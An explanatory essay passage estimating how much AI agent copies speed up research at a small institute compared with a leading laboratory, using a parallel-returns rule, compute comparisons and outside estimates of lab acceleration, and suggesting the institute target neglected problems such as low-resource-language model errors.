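In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) credits most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to 机器之心, many took far fewer.

The final training run cost less than $111 million, which is much less than many people thought a leading model would cost to train. But that figure is a poor guide to what a small institute would have to spend, because the institute doesn't have Anthropic's algorithms. It would have to rediscover them through many experiments, some of them large, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

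Suppose a leading laboratory has 1,000 times as many copies and experiment chips as the institute, and each of its copies does twice as much useful work. Greenblatt's rule, with a parallel returns exponent of 0.5, gives these effects on the laboratory's pace.

| Advantage of the laboratory | Effect on its pace |
|---|---|
| 1,000 times as many copies | 6.7 times |
| 1,000 times as many experiment chips | 22 times |
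| Copies that do twice as much | 1.5 times |
| All three | About 220 times |

The better model contributes least here, but the rule probably understates it, because it treats a better copy as merely a faster one.

### Faster than before, and still falling behind

The institute can gain a lot from its 300 copies even if it is 220 times slower than the laboratory. Its thirty researchers work 1,200 hours a week, and the copies work 50,400. If an agent-hour is worth six minutes of a researcher's time, the copies raise total labour 5.2-fold, but they also take a fifth of the chips away from experiments. Under Greenblatt's rule, with the same exponent, the institute would make progress 1.4 times as fast as before. If an agent-hour is worth a full hour of a researcher's time, it would make progress 2.5 times as fast.

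That is a good return on $2.8 million. An agent-hour would need to be worth only about 40 seconds of a researcher's time to make up for the chips the copies use, but it would have to be worth more to justify the cost of renting the chips.

Leading laboratories are speeding up too. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has sped up by a factor of about two, and attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli thinks that share is too high, because Anthropic would have had good reason to expand its research compute as AI made its staff more productive. Allowing for this lowers AI's share to less than half, so AI alone would speed up progress by a factor of less than 1.5, instead of 1.8. The lower figure is a better guide for an institute that can't buy more chips whenever its agents improve.

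Suppose the institute used to move at 1% of the laboratory's pace, and the laboratory then becomes twice as fast. If the institute becomes 2.5 times as fast, it will move at 1.25% of the laboratory's pace. If it becomes only 1.4 times as fast, it will move at 0.7%. Either way, the institute gets results sooner than before, but the laboratory's lead grows faster than it used to.

Downloading a better model would close more of the gap than the fleet's own discoveries would. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro 99 days after K3, and it scored 11 points higher on the index. An institute trying to make K3.1 Pro better at everything would have to beat that pace with 400 chips, or its work would be out of date when the next version appeared.

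The institute has a much better chance with a problem that the large companies are neglecting. For example, it could write a reliable test for mistakes that open-weight models make in a less widely spoken language, and have some of its teams of five look for training methods that fix them. A laboratory with 300,000 copies could solve the same problem sooner if it tried, but the institute can still finish first if no such laboratory is working on it.
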